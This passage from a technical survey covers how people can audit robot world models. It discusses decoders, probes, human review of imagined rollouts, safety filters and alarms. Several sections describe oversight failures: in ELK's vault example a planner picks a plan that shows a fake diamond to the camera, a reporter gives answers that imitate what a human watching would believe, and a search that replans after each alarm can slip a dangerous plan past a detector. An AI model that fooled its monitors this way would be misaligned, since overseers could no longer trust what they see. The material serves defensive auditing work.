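| Low predicted reward | It adds unsafe states, which are rare in recordings | The block lies on the floor |
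| Distance from earlier queries | It adds variety | The arm reaches into an unused corner |

Programs that applied the true reward stood in for users in these experiments, so the results test the choice of questions and not human judgement. In a navigation task, the agent started in a corner far from a trap during training and right beside the trap during the test. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that asked only about trajectories from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. Much of that difference came from how Reddy and colleagues designed the task, since ReQueST could ask about any position on the map, including those the training agent would hardly ever reach.

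In a car-racing game with images as input, the four rules clearly beat random sampling from the world model. ReQueST did best there when every step of a query had to follow the world model's predictions. With $\lambda$ at zero, the search can produce scenes that a person can't interpret. In an audit, too, the most informative rollout is useless if the reviewer can't tell what is happening in it.

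### A test with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with paid contractors. The agent sees a simulated 3D arena in the first person and has to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings for the world model. Contractors then spent 10 hours judging 700 imagined clips, drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was.

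Even in the best case, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning to avoid it. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and all of those during training were mistakes contractors made while recording. But its agent collected only two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new labels. Safety at test time barely changed. The contractors had marked closeness to the edge as bad, so they could teach the agent about falls without seeing one. Some hazards have no such warning sign, as in the paper's example of a porcelain cup held high above a stone floor, which is safe until the gripper opens.

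In each planning round, this system's planner decodes 100 frames for each of 128 random plans, and the reward model scores all 12,800 of them. But when a dangerous red block was outside the first frame, the world model drew blocks in arbitrary places, so the experimenters made the agent start facing the centre of the arena. Such inaccurate rollouts are much less of a problem for labelling clips than for approving plans. A contractor's label still correctly teaches the reward model that being close to a red block is bad, but an overseer using the same clip to approve a plan would be checking the wrong spot. Rahtz and colleagues say that one could in principle verify an agent by running it inside the world model, but that theirs was neither coherent nor accurate enough.

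### Judging more realistic video

Newer models produce far better images, which makes faults harder to spot. In a study of GameNGen, a generative version of the game *Doom*, people distinguished real screenshots from generated ones only 58 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues cite the study in their August 2026 survey of world models as simulators.

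Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, could watch more clips than people can. The survey describes MIND, a benchmark of 8,972 question-and-answer pairs. The gap between these models and humans on MIND grows as rollouts get longer. An overseer could therefore give short clips to a vision-language model and long ones to people, ideally after measuring the gap on the rollouts in question.

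Two other benchmarks in the survey rely less on how a clip looks. *What-If World* uses 319 pairs of clips that differ by one intervention and checks whether the outcome changes in the expected direction. *RoboWM-Bench* extracts the robot's actions from a generated video and carries them out. If a model predicts a convincing success for actions that would fail, a reviewer might approve it, but such tests can expose the error.

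### The vault

Even if the world model is accurate and the decoder is perfect, the decoded image predicts only what a camera will record. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what happens when planners search for futures that look good on camera.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarizes an example in which a diamond sits in a vault full of automatic defences. A predictor takes the vault's video and a plan for the defences and predicts the next frames. A planner then looks for plans whose predicted video ends with the diamond still in place. One plan traps a robber. Another puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera while the robber takes the real one. The two predicted videos are identical, so people will rate the plans equally, however carefully they watch.

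The predictor may still represent the difference internally, because it has to work out that the screen will go up. One could train a second network, a *reporter*, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, contrasts two reporters that such training might produce. A *direct translator* answers based on what the predictor's state implies about the vault. A *human simulator* answers based on what a person watching the video would believe. Asked whether the diamond is still there after the screen goes up, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. They agree wherever people can see what happened, so labels from those scenes can't show which one the training produced.

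The center received 197 proposals for solving this problem and paid out $274,000, but it also described counterexamples to the main approaches. One group of entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer for both vaults. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video.

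Ordinary robots don't need to deceive anyone to have the same problem:

- The arm's elbow may hit a shelf outside the frame while the gripper, in view, moves the block perfectly. A second camera can fix this, as long as the world model also predicts its images.
- A still frame of the block at the table's edge looks the same whether the block has stopped or is sliding. Reviewers need a short clip, or an arrow drawn from a tested velocity probe.
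- Two images may match while the planner's scores for them differ. Printing the score under each frame makes the mismatch visible. Rahtz and colleagues did something similar by steering through their world model with a keyboard while a graph showed the predicted reward.

### Goals and costs without images

A decoder-free system can still accept a photograph as its goal, as LeWorldModel and LePlanner do. The photograph shows how the table should look at the end, but not what the arm must avoid on the way.

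Bansal and colleagues found that a controller trained to reach the goal at the end of its plan may never quite reach it. The controller carries out the first part of the plan, then replans and gets a new deadline each time, which they call "horizon-reset procrastination". The training objective looked reasonable, and the fault appeared only when somebody watched what the robot did. LePlanner instead trains on the distance to the goal at the time when the goal occurred in the recording, and on staying there afterwards. The ordinary search, which also scores only the end of the plan, succeeded on 34 per cent of Push-T trials when it replanned after every block of actions and 90 per cent when it carried out five blocks first. These results fit the same explanation.

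LeCun's case for *objective-driven AI* gives costs the central role. An agent chooses actions by minimizing a cost over predicted states, and its designers add terms that make forbidden states expensive. (Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun has left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI.) For the arm, such a cost might be

$$C=\|\hat z_H-z_g\|^2+w\sum_{t=1}^{H}g(\hat z_t),$$

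where $g$ is 1 if a hand is close to the gripper and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is large. This has real advantages over human review. It covers every candidate plan, it never gets tired, and it acts before the arm moves. It also covers the whole predicted path, unlike LeWorldModel's own cost, although LeWorldModel predicts only one state for every five actions and a brief contact could fall between two of them.

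### Who checks the cost?

Nobody can write "a hand is close to the gripper" as a formula over 192 unlabelled numbers, so someone has to train $g$ on examples. That makes $g$ a probe whose output affects the planner's choices. It fails if the encoder has discarded the information about the hand. If the labels come from people watching the same camera, $g$ may also learn to detect only hands that are visible on camera, just as a reporter may learn what people would believe rather than what is true. Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and a cost function on latent states needs that mapping.

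A thought experiment from the prize results suggests a test. In a series of robberies, the screen goes up a little faster each time, until it goes up entirely between two frames. A direct translator's answers hardly change from the last visible attempt to the first invisible one, whereas a human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". An auditor can run a similar test by moving a dummy hand behind a box in small steps while a second camera records where it is. If $g$ drops to zero as soon as the hand is out of view, the cost protects only visible hands. The center warns that sudden jumps aren't a reliable sign of a bad reporter in general, because an honest reporter's answers may also jump if the predictor's internal state does. In the dummy-hand test, the second camera provides the right answer, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on smoothness.

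The planner's search also finds errors in $g$, much as it finds errors in the world model. Suppose 900 of 9,000 candidate plans pass through the space where someone's hand is, and these plans score best before any penalty because they are the shortest. If the cost term penalizes 99 per cent of them, nine escape on average. If the misses are independent, the search will almost certainly choose a plan that escaped.

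If the same detector checks only the finished plan, it catches a dangerous winner 99 per cent of the time, and the arm stops. The arm has to stay stopped until a person looks, because a planner that searched again after each alarm would have a 63 per cent chance of getting a dangerous plan past the detector within a hundred attempts. The numbers will differ in practice, since a detector that misses one dangerous plan will often miss similar ones, but there is still reason to keep one detector out of the search. A designer can use one detector to penalise dangerous plans during the search and another, trained on different data and preferably from another camera, as the alarm.

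LePlanner's training already includes a penalty for unusual actions. Bansal and colleagues fit a probability model to recorded blocks of actions, given the latent context, and penalize a planned block only if it is less typical than 95 per cent of the recorded ones. This keeps plans close to actions the world model has some data about. The penalty doesn't measure safety, though. A push that often knocked over a cup in the recordings incurs no extra penalty, while a harmless but unusual detour around the cup may incur a large one.

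### Alarms and safety filters

A probe-based alarm needs a named hazard, but Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes an alarm that works without one. Researchers would collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and use the predictor's weights to explain why it predicts that image. The explanation would be roughly that light reflects off an object that stays put. In a new scene, the alarm would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image doesn't change but the explanation no longer holds.

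When the center published this idea, it still lacked an adequate definition of an explanation, but it suggested small worlds for testing such alarms. In one, two cameras detect only colour, a pressure plate measures only weight, and a robot can push rocks. The alarm has to distinguish a diamond that stayed in place from a diamond-coloured rock in front of the cameras and a diamond-weight rock on the plate. An auditor could test any latent alarm in a world like this before relying on it with a robot.

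A *safety filter* goes further and overrides the planner. It checks each action just before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safer one if necessary. To build one on latent states, designers train a margin $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe states and negative for failures, and then compute

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(\hat f(z,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\hat f$ is the predictor. $V(z)$ is the worst margin the robot would meet from $z$ onward if it did its best to stay safe. Suppose the arm is swinging a full cup of coffee so fast that even braking will spill it. Nothing has spilled yet, so $\ell$ is $+1$, but every available action leads to a state with a margin of $-1$, so $V$ is $-1$. The filter has to act earlier, when braking still works, and it does so by rejecting any action whose next state has a $V$ below a set threshold. A person looking at a decoded frame of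 the upright cup would probably see nothing wrong.

The filter's output depends on the encoder, the predictor, the margin and, in a large latent space, a network that approximates $V$. In the safety survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues list shielding, a related defence that blocks unsafe actions, at the action stage, and SafeDreamer, a safety-oriented relative of Dreamer, at the planning stage. They warn that models that both act and evaluate can fail in both roles at once because the roles share representations and data. Any monitor that uses the planner's latent state, including a filter, has this weakness.

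An auditor can test a filter directly by putting water in a plastic cup, bringing the robot to states that $V$ rates as barely safe, and counting how often the substitute action prevents a spill. States rated as barely unsafe need the same test, because operators will be tempted to switch off a filter that intervenes constantly.

### Can operators verify a latent state?

In their August survey, Wang and colleagues argue that operators of safety-critical systems need to understand and verify the system's state, and that they can't do this from a latent vector. They suggest that a trained "representation translator" could turn latent states into readable facts, but found no systematic work on one.

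Probes and post-hoc decoders partly translate a world model's internal states. A nonlinear probe recovers the block's location from LeWorldModel almost perfectly, so an operator can use its reading much like a simulator's coordinate, provided the test conditions match. The survey included only five JEPA papers among its 163 implementations, and its literature search ended on 30 June 2026, before LePlanner's comparison of real, encoded and predicted frames came out in September. The claim is therefore too strong for any fact that someone has named and tested. It is more plausible for an operator's open question, "Is anything wrong here?", because probes cover only a list of facts and a post-hoc decoder may omit or invent the rest.

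Images also fail the survey's standard, which doesn't count a picture as a way to query an object's position or mass. VectorWorld, one of the six systems that passed, represents a driving scene as a graph of lanes and vehicles with labelled fields. Users of an ordinary video model have to run a separate detector over its frames and accept that detector's errors. A tested probe is better than a picture for verifying that the block will stop four centimetres from the edge, though a picture is better for noticing the candle if the decoder can draw candles.

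### Choosing which rollouts to review

One Push-T plan can use 9,000 rollouts. Looking at the last frame of each for one second would take two and a half hours. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors took about 50 seconds per clip, based on the total hours (the paper's own estimate is 90 seconds), even though a clip covers less than a second of behaviour. At that pace, reviewing a single plan would take almost 130 hours.

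LePlanner reduces the number of predicted states per plan from about 45,000 to 20, because it makes one proposal and three revisions, each five steps long. A person could look at all 20 states, but would see only the plans LePlanner proposed and none of the alternatives its training taught it to avoid.

A reviewer who approves plans before the arm moves should see the winning rollout and the best-scoring plan that does something clearly different, along with both scores. Without the second plan, the reviewer can't tell whether a safer option was available with nearly the same score. The same view should include any predicted state that set off an alarm, even if it lasts only one frame.

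An auditor reviewing many logged plans has more time, and the four rules of Reddy and colleagues carry over well. The auditor can pick rollouts on which several independently trained cost models disagree, those with the best and worst scores, and those farthest from anything already reviewed. The best-scoring rollouts are worth comparing with what the robot then did, because the search favours plans whose outcomes the model overrates. Pairs of rollouts with matching images but different scores are also worth including.

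Deliberately chosen clips can't show how common a fault is, so reviewers also need to judge some random ones. But random clips alone would waste most of their time. In the first round with contractors, only about 10 of 500 random trajectories showed the agent eating an apple, which was the goal of the task.

Combining an alarm with random sampling works better. Suppose an alarm flags 90 of the 9,000 rollouts, and reviewers watch 60 flagged and 60 unflagged clips, each drawn at random from its group. If 30 of the flagged clips are dangerous, the flagged group probably contains about 45 dangerous rollouts. If none of the unflagged clips is dangerous, the rate in that group could still be as high as 4.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or more than 430 rollouts. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore in the unflagged group, so reviewers should spend their next hour there. If a vision-language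 model pre-sorts the clips, people should also check a sample of the clips it doesn't flag.

Reviewers make mistakes too, particularly on repetitive work. Rahtz and colleagues call their contractors' task extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness. To find bad labels, the researchers trained a small reward model on all the labels and sorted the clips by how badly the model fitted each clip's label. The worst-fitting clips tended to have serious labelling errors. This method finds labels that contradict the others, but not hazards that every reviewer overlooks. To check for such oversights, an auditor can mix in decoded rollouts from recorded accidents, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and count how many the reviewers catch.

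## Choosing to train with a decoder, add one later or do without

Reviewers can label or approve an imagined future only if they have pictures of it. Developers can train the world model with a decoder, fit one to the finished model, or do without images. Only training with a decoder changes what the agent learns, and developers have to choose it before training starts.

### Where the gradients go

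Suppose the encoder $E$ has weights $\theta$ and the decoder $D$ has weights $\phi$. A built-in decoder adds an image term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(\theta)+\beta\,\|D_\phi(z)-x\|^2,\qquad z=E_\theta(x).$$

Here $x$ is the camera image, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ is the sum of all the other loss terms, and $\beta$ is the weight on the image error. Training reduces the image error by adjusting both the decoder and, through $z$, the encoder. A *detached* decoder receives the same $z$, but training treats it as fixed, so the image error has no effect on the encoder.

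For example, take a warning light that is green ($c=1$) or red ($c=-1$) equally often. The encoder stores it in one latent number as $vc$, with $v=0.1$, which is a faint trace. The decoder multiplies that number by $d$ and paints the result, so its squared error is $(dv-1)^2$. The error changes with the two weights at the rates

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v}=2d(dv-1),\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial d}=2v(dv-1).$$

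If $d$ starts at 1, these are −1.8 and −0.18. Joint training therefore strengthens the trace, and $v$ ends up at about 0.8 if no other loss interferes. With a detached decoder, $v$ stays at 0.1 and $d$ rises to 10. Both decoders then reconstruct the light perfectly.

In the two models behind those pictures, the squared distance between the red and green states is 0.04 with the detached decoder and about 2.5 with the joint one. LeWorldModel's planner uses distances of this kind, so the light hardly affects planning in the first model and may affect it a great deal in the second. A clear picture from a detached or post-hoc decoder shows that the latent state contains a fact, but not that the fact affects planning.

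*Dreamer-CDP* uses detached decoders to show what its agents retain without reconstruction. An auditor can check that a decoder is detached by computing the gradient of the image error alone, which should be zero for every weight in the encoder and predictor. Gradient clipping is also worth checking, because if the training code scales all gradients by their combined size, a large decoder gradient shrinks the world model's updates even when the decoder is detached. A decoder added after training avoids this problem, but a detached one can show the latent state while the model is still learning.

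### LeCun's argument against predicting pixels

LeCun's case against generative models in 2026 is partly that pixel prediction is ill-posed. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese version of his keynote at the ECCV 2026 computer vision conference, gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in and whether the light changes, and the present frame doesn't contain that information. A JEPA's encoder should therefore discard what can't be predicted and keep the structure that planning needs. LeCun ends the keynote by advising researchers to give up generative models.

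LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same programme as a tool for science. For that use, LeCun wants systems that find an abstract representation of a phenomenon and make predictions within it. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) says AMI's agents plan by searching over such predictions, which does not require images.

The room-corner argument applies most directly to a model that has to output one definite next frame. A video generator can instead sample one of the possible frames, as DIAMOND does. Dreamer's decoder has an easier task in training because it reconstructs a frame that the encoder has already received. If someone has just walked in, the decoder doesn't have to predict their arrival, and the image term trains the encoder to keep information about the person even though the KL terms push it to discard that information.

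LeCun's example also raises a safety concern, since a robot needs to register a person entering the room. A JEPA's prediction loss doesn't distinguish between giving up on predicting when someone will come in, which is harmless, and dropping the fact that someone has come in, which can do a lot of harm. The encoder may still keep the person, because people who enter a room usually stay in view for a while and so become partly predictable, but an auditor would have to test whether it does.

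### Taking the decoder out of Dreamer

Reconstruction gives the model something to learn from in every frame, even when there is no reward. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 depends more on this signal than on gradients from reward and value. The Crafter score of 3.2 per cent, obtained with the image loss removed and not replaced, supports this. Anyone training without a decoder therefore has to decide what to replace reconstruction with.

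*Dreamer-CDP* replaces the decoder with a prediction of the next image's features, which is made from the agent's memory and scored against the real features by cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two vectors). The table compares this agent with DreamerV3 and two older decoder-free versions, MuDreamer and DreamerPro. MuDreamer learns partly by predicting actions and values, and DreamerPro by matching differently shifted copies of the same image.

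| Agent | Crafter score, per cent |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Dreamer-CDP, no gradients from reward | 12.7 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP, no KL terms | 6.3 ± 1.9 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 ± 0.5 |

Dreamer-CDP's result comes from seven runs of a million steps each. The figures for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro come from earlier publications, so nobody ran all the agents side by side. The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). A method that changes which past experience the agent replays scored 19.4, higher than both.

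Dreamer-CDP also collected less reward than DreamerV3, 9.8 against 11.7, so the claim that it matches Dreamer on Crafter is true of the score but doubtful for the reward. The two measures can disagree because the Crafter score favours discovery. Reaching a new achievement in 1 per cent of episodes raises the score more than improving an old one from 90 to 100 per cent. The score is therefore a sensible measure of exploration but a poor guide to reliability, which matters more to an auditor.

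Zenke Lab's *New paper*, a short announcement of this work, mentions savings in computation only as a possibility. Morihira and colleagues measured them for R2-Dreamer. On one graphics card, R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours to run a million steps of a simulated walking task, compared with 7.0 hours for their reproduction of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the official version. Removing a decoder saves time only if the replacement needs less computation. DreamerPro took 10.4 hours because it has to process extra copies of each image.

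### Small objects and long memories

R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on average across 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies that an agent has to move) and 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Morihira and colleagues used five random seeds and ten test episodes per seed. They also built a harder set of five tasks, DMC-Subtle, by shrinking the objects that matter to each task. In one, the agent has to catch a ball a twelfth of its usual size, and in another, a two-link arm has to reach a target a third of its usual width. That target covers a ninth as many pixels as usual, so drawing it correctly reduces Dreamer's image loss by only a ninth as much.

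R2-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3 and the decoder-free baselines on these tasks, which is good evidence that reconstruction can miss small objects. Part of the gap with DreamerV3 could come from the software, though, because the DreamerV3 scores come from the official code and R2-Dreamer runs on the team's reproduction. Shifting the images at random during training, which many decoder-free methods rely on, made R2-Dreamer worse on the small objects. Morihira and colleagues left moving, irrelevant backgrounds for later work, so an auditor can't assume that R2-Dreamer would keep information about a small hazard irrelevant to the task.

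Memory is a separate problem. The image term trains the latent state to reconstruct the current frame, so it does little directly to help the state retain an object that the agent has turned away from. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, tried to fix this with NE-Dreamer, which uses a small transformer to predict the encoder's features for the next frame from the history of states and actions. They tested it on four DeepMind Lab tasks in which an agent in a 3D maze of rooms has to remember what it saw earlier. Each agent had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps with five seeds.

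NE-Dreamer outperformed DreamerV3 by a wide margin, but it also outperformed R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro, which have no decoder either. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when Bredis and colleagues made the model match features of the current frame instead of the next one, and removing the transformer had a similar effect. The improvement therefore came from prediction across time. An agent that both predicts the next features and reconstructs the image might do just as well, but the study didn't test one.

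Bredis and colleagues also fitted post-hoc decoders to the frozen latent states of three agents. In the example sequences, the important object stays visible from frame to frame in NE-Dreamer's decoded images. In the images from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, it can appear in one frame and fade in the next, although the scene hasn't changed. A few examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that training with a decoder doesn't guarantee a stable picture. The researchers leave open whether their method can match reconstruction where fine visual detail matters.

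### Adding reconstruction to a model that plans without it

Two teams ran the opposite experiment on Push-T. Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, and success fell from 96.0 to 86.0 per cent. They suggest that the loss makes the model encode visual detail that control doesn't need. The warning light example shows how this could happen. The arm can't change the light, so the light would add the same amount to every plan's cost if the model predicted it perfectly. But if prediction errors make the light's colour vary from plan to plan, the extra weight on the light distorts the ranking of plans.

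The size of the effect is uncertain. The 96 per cent figure comes from three training runs on the same 50 test problems, so a difference of ten points is about five problems. The results also varied more with the decoder loss, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points compared with 2.8 without it.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, found a similar drop, from 92 to 80 per cent, when they sent the decoder's gradients into the predictor. The two results are not fully comparable, because DINO-WM's encoder stays frozen and reconstruction couldn't change what it stored about an image. The loss could only change how the predictor computed future features. The experiment shows that image gradients can harm a predictor, but it doesn't test whether they help an encoder keep visible facts.

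Push-T is also a simple scene with no bystanders to avoid. Nearly everything that moves matters, so a reconstruction loss can preserve little that the model would otherwise lose. The two results are a good reason not to add a built-in decoder casually, but they don't measure the downside of having one in general.

Images from DINO-WM's ordinary, separately trained decoder can also make a bad model look good. DINO-WM succeeded in 8 per cent of Push-T trials when trained on 200 trajectories and in 92 per cent when trained on 18,500. The structural similarity between decoded predictions and real frames was already 0.949 with the smaller training set and rose only to 0.987, so that score alone would not have shown that planning with the first model almost always failed. LPIPS was more sensitive and fell from 0.056 to 0.005.

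### How long planning takes

*V-JEPA 2* reports the best-known speed comparison. It tested V-JEPA 2-AC against Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, for planning on the same kind of robot arm, after fine-tuning Cosmos on the DROID recordings. Both planners used the cross-entropy method on one RTX 4090 graphics card, looked one action ahead and refined their candidate actions ten times. Each skill had ten trials.

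| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per refinement | 80 | 800 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took a fifteenth as long as Cosmos and evaluated ten times as many candidates, which makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. Picking up and placing an object takes up to 18 actions. At these speeds, planning all 18 takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and just under 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC.

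Cosmos is slower because it is a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor has about 300 million and predicts without repeated denoising. Decoding doesn't explain the gap, because both planners scored plans by comparing a predicted latent state with the latent state of a goal photograph, which doesn't require a decoded image. The success rates are also hard to compare, because Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates and the researchers who ran it knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

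Decoder-free models also differ greatly in planning speed. DINO-WM took 53 seconds on an A6000 card to run a search with 100 candidates and ten refinements. LeWorldModel plans in under a second because it uses far fewer tokens per image, and Maes and colleagues measured it at up to 48 times the speed of DINO-WM. Dreamer doesn't search when it acts, so removing its decoder wouldn't make it respond faster.

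An auditor who is told that images would make planning too slow should ask how many images would be decoded. Decoding all 9,000 candidates would take a lot of compute, but showing the chosen plan and one alternative after the search has finished takes only ten images for LeWorldModel.

### Middle courses

One compromise is to keep more of the image's layout in the latent state without reconstructing pixels. Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM's usual grid of patch features with a single summary vector from the same pretrained encoder. On Push-T, decoded predictions had an LPIPS error of 0.007 with the grid and 0.039 with the summary vector. But the grid has 75,264 numbers, and the planner has to predict all of them for every candidate, a step LeWorldModel avoids and which accounts for much of its speed advantage.

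Another option is to reconstruct the whole image but give some pixels more weight. In the earlier arithmetic, a slight error in brightness everywhere added about ten times as much to the loss as leaving out a tiny object, so weighting the object's pixels ten times as heavily makes the two about equal. Developers would need to know where the object is in every training image, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on real video. The ablations in LeWorldModel and DINO-WM compare full reconstruction with none, so they don't show how well a model trained with weighted reconstruction would plan.

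Developers can also train the latent state to predict chosen facts instead of an image. This option has better support, since DreamerV3 already predicts reward and the end of an episode this way. Blocking the reward gradients lowered Dreamer-CDP's average score from 16.2 to 12.7, so training the latent state to predict reward probably helped. Predicting the demonstrator's actions also helped LeWAM keep task facts in the probe tests. But MuDreamer scored only 7.3 on Crafter, which suggests that relying on a narrow target is risky. *Dreamer-CDP* attributes that low score to how little the actions reveal in that game.

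For the arm and the block, developers could train a small network to output "a hand is near the gripper" from the latent state, and let its gradients reach the encoder. This directly trains the encoder to keep information about the hand. They should also train the network on predicted states, or the predictor may lose that information a few steps later. Once developers have trained on this output, it no longer counts as an independent check. An auditor should fit a fresh probe on new scenes, with people and clothing that the training set didn't include.

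Wang and colleagues recommend research into both hybrids of the main kinds of world model and explicit readings of a scene's state.

### Matching the choice to the audit

It is usually sensible to start with a post-hoc decoder, because it doesn't change the agent and the auditor can discard it. If probes then show that the latent state lacks a fact the robot needs, no later decoder can recover it, so the developers have to retrain with that fact, or the whole image, as a target. Retraining produces a different agent, so they must repeat the earlier planning and safety tests.

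An investigator should never explain a failure by retraining the model with a decoder and watching the new version, because the new version may not fail in the same way.

A diffusion decoder can also make reviewers' labels inconsistent. Suppose it invents a falling cup in half the pictures it draws from one latent state. Reviewers will label that state both safe and unsafe, and a reward model that reads the state can't learn anything from the disagreement. A blurry picture is better because reviewers can mark it "can't tell".

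An overseer can approve plans only if the agent makes them, as LeWorldModel does. The overseer can still run an imagined rollout for Dreamer, but has to treat it as a forecast of what the agent will do.

| Audit need | Option that serves | Checks that go with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a hazard that someone has named | No decoder: a probe for the hazard, plus a detector with its own camera. Retrain with the hazard as a target if the probe fails. | Missed cases and false alarms on new scenes; the same probe on predicted states | Labelled scenes and a second sensor; retraining means repeating earlier tests |
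| Spotting a hazard that nobody has listed | Built-in decoder, with the real camera image alongside | Paint objects out of real frames and see whether the decoded picture changes; draw many rollouts | About 60 per cent more training time than R2-Dreamer in one comparison; possibly worse planning |
| Explaining a failure | Post-hoc decoder on the exact model that failed, or its built-in decoder if it has one | Real, encoded and predicted frames in three rows; probes; an edit to the suspected cause, followed by replanning | Training a small decoder, and recordings from the failed run; the agent stays as it was |
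| Approving a plan | Post-hoc or built-in decoder, used only on the chosen plan and a different runner-up | Scores beside the pictures; predicted against achieved outcomes; a test of whether longer searches make plans worse | A few decoded images per plan, and a robot that waits for the reviewer |
| Collecting human labels | Built-in decoder, or a post-hoc decoder trained on squared error | Known accidents mixed in with the clips; a "can't tell" answer; a test that the latent state holds what reviewers are labelling | Mostly reviewers' time, plus new labels if retraining changes the latent state |
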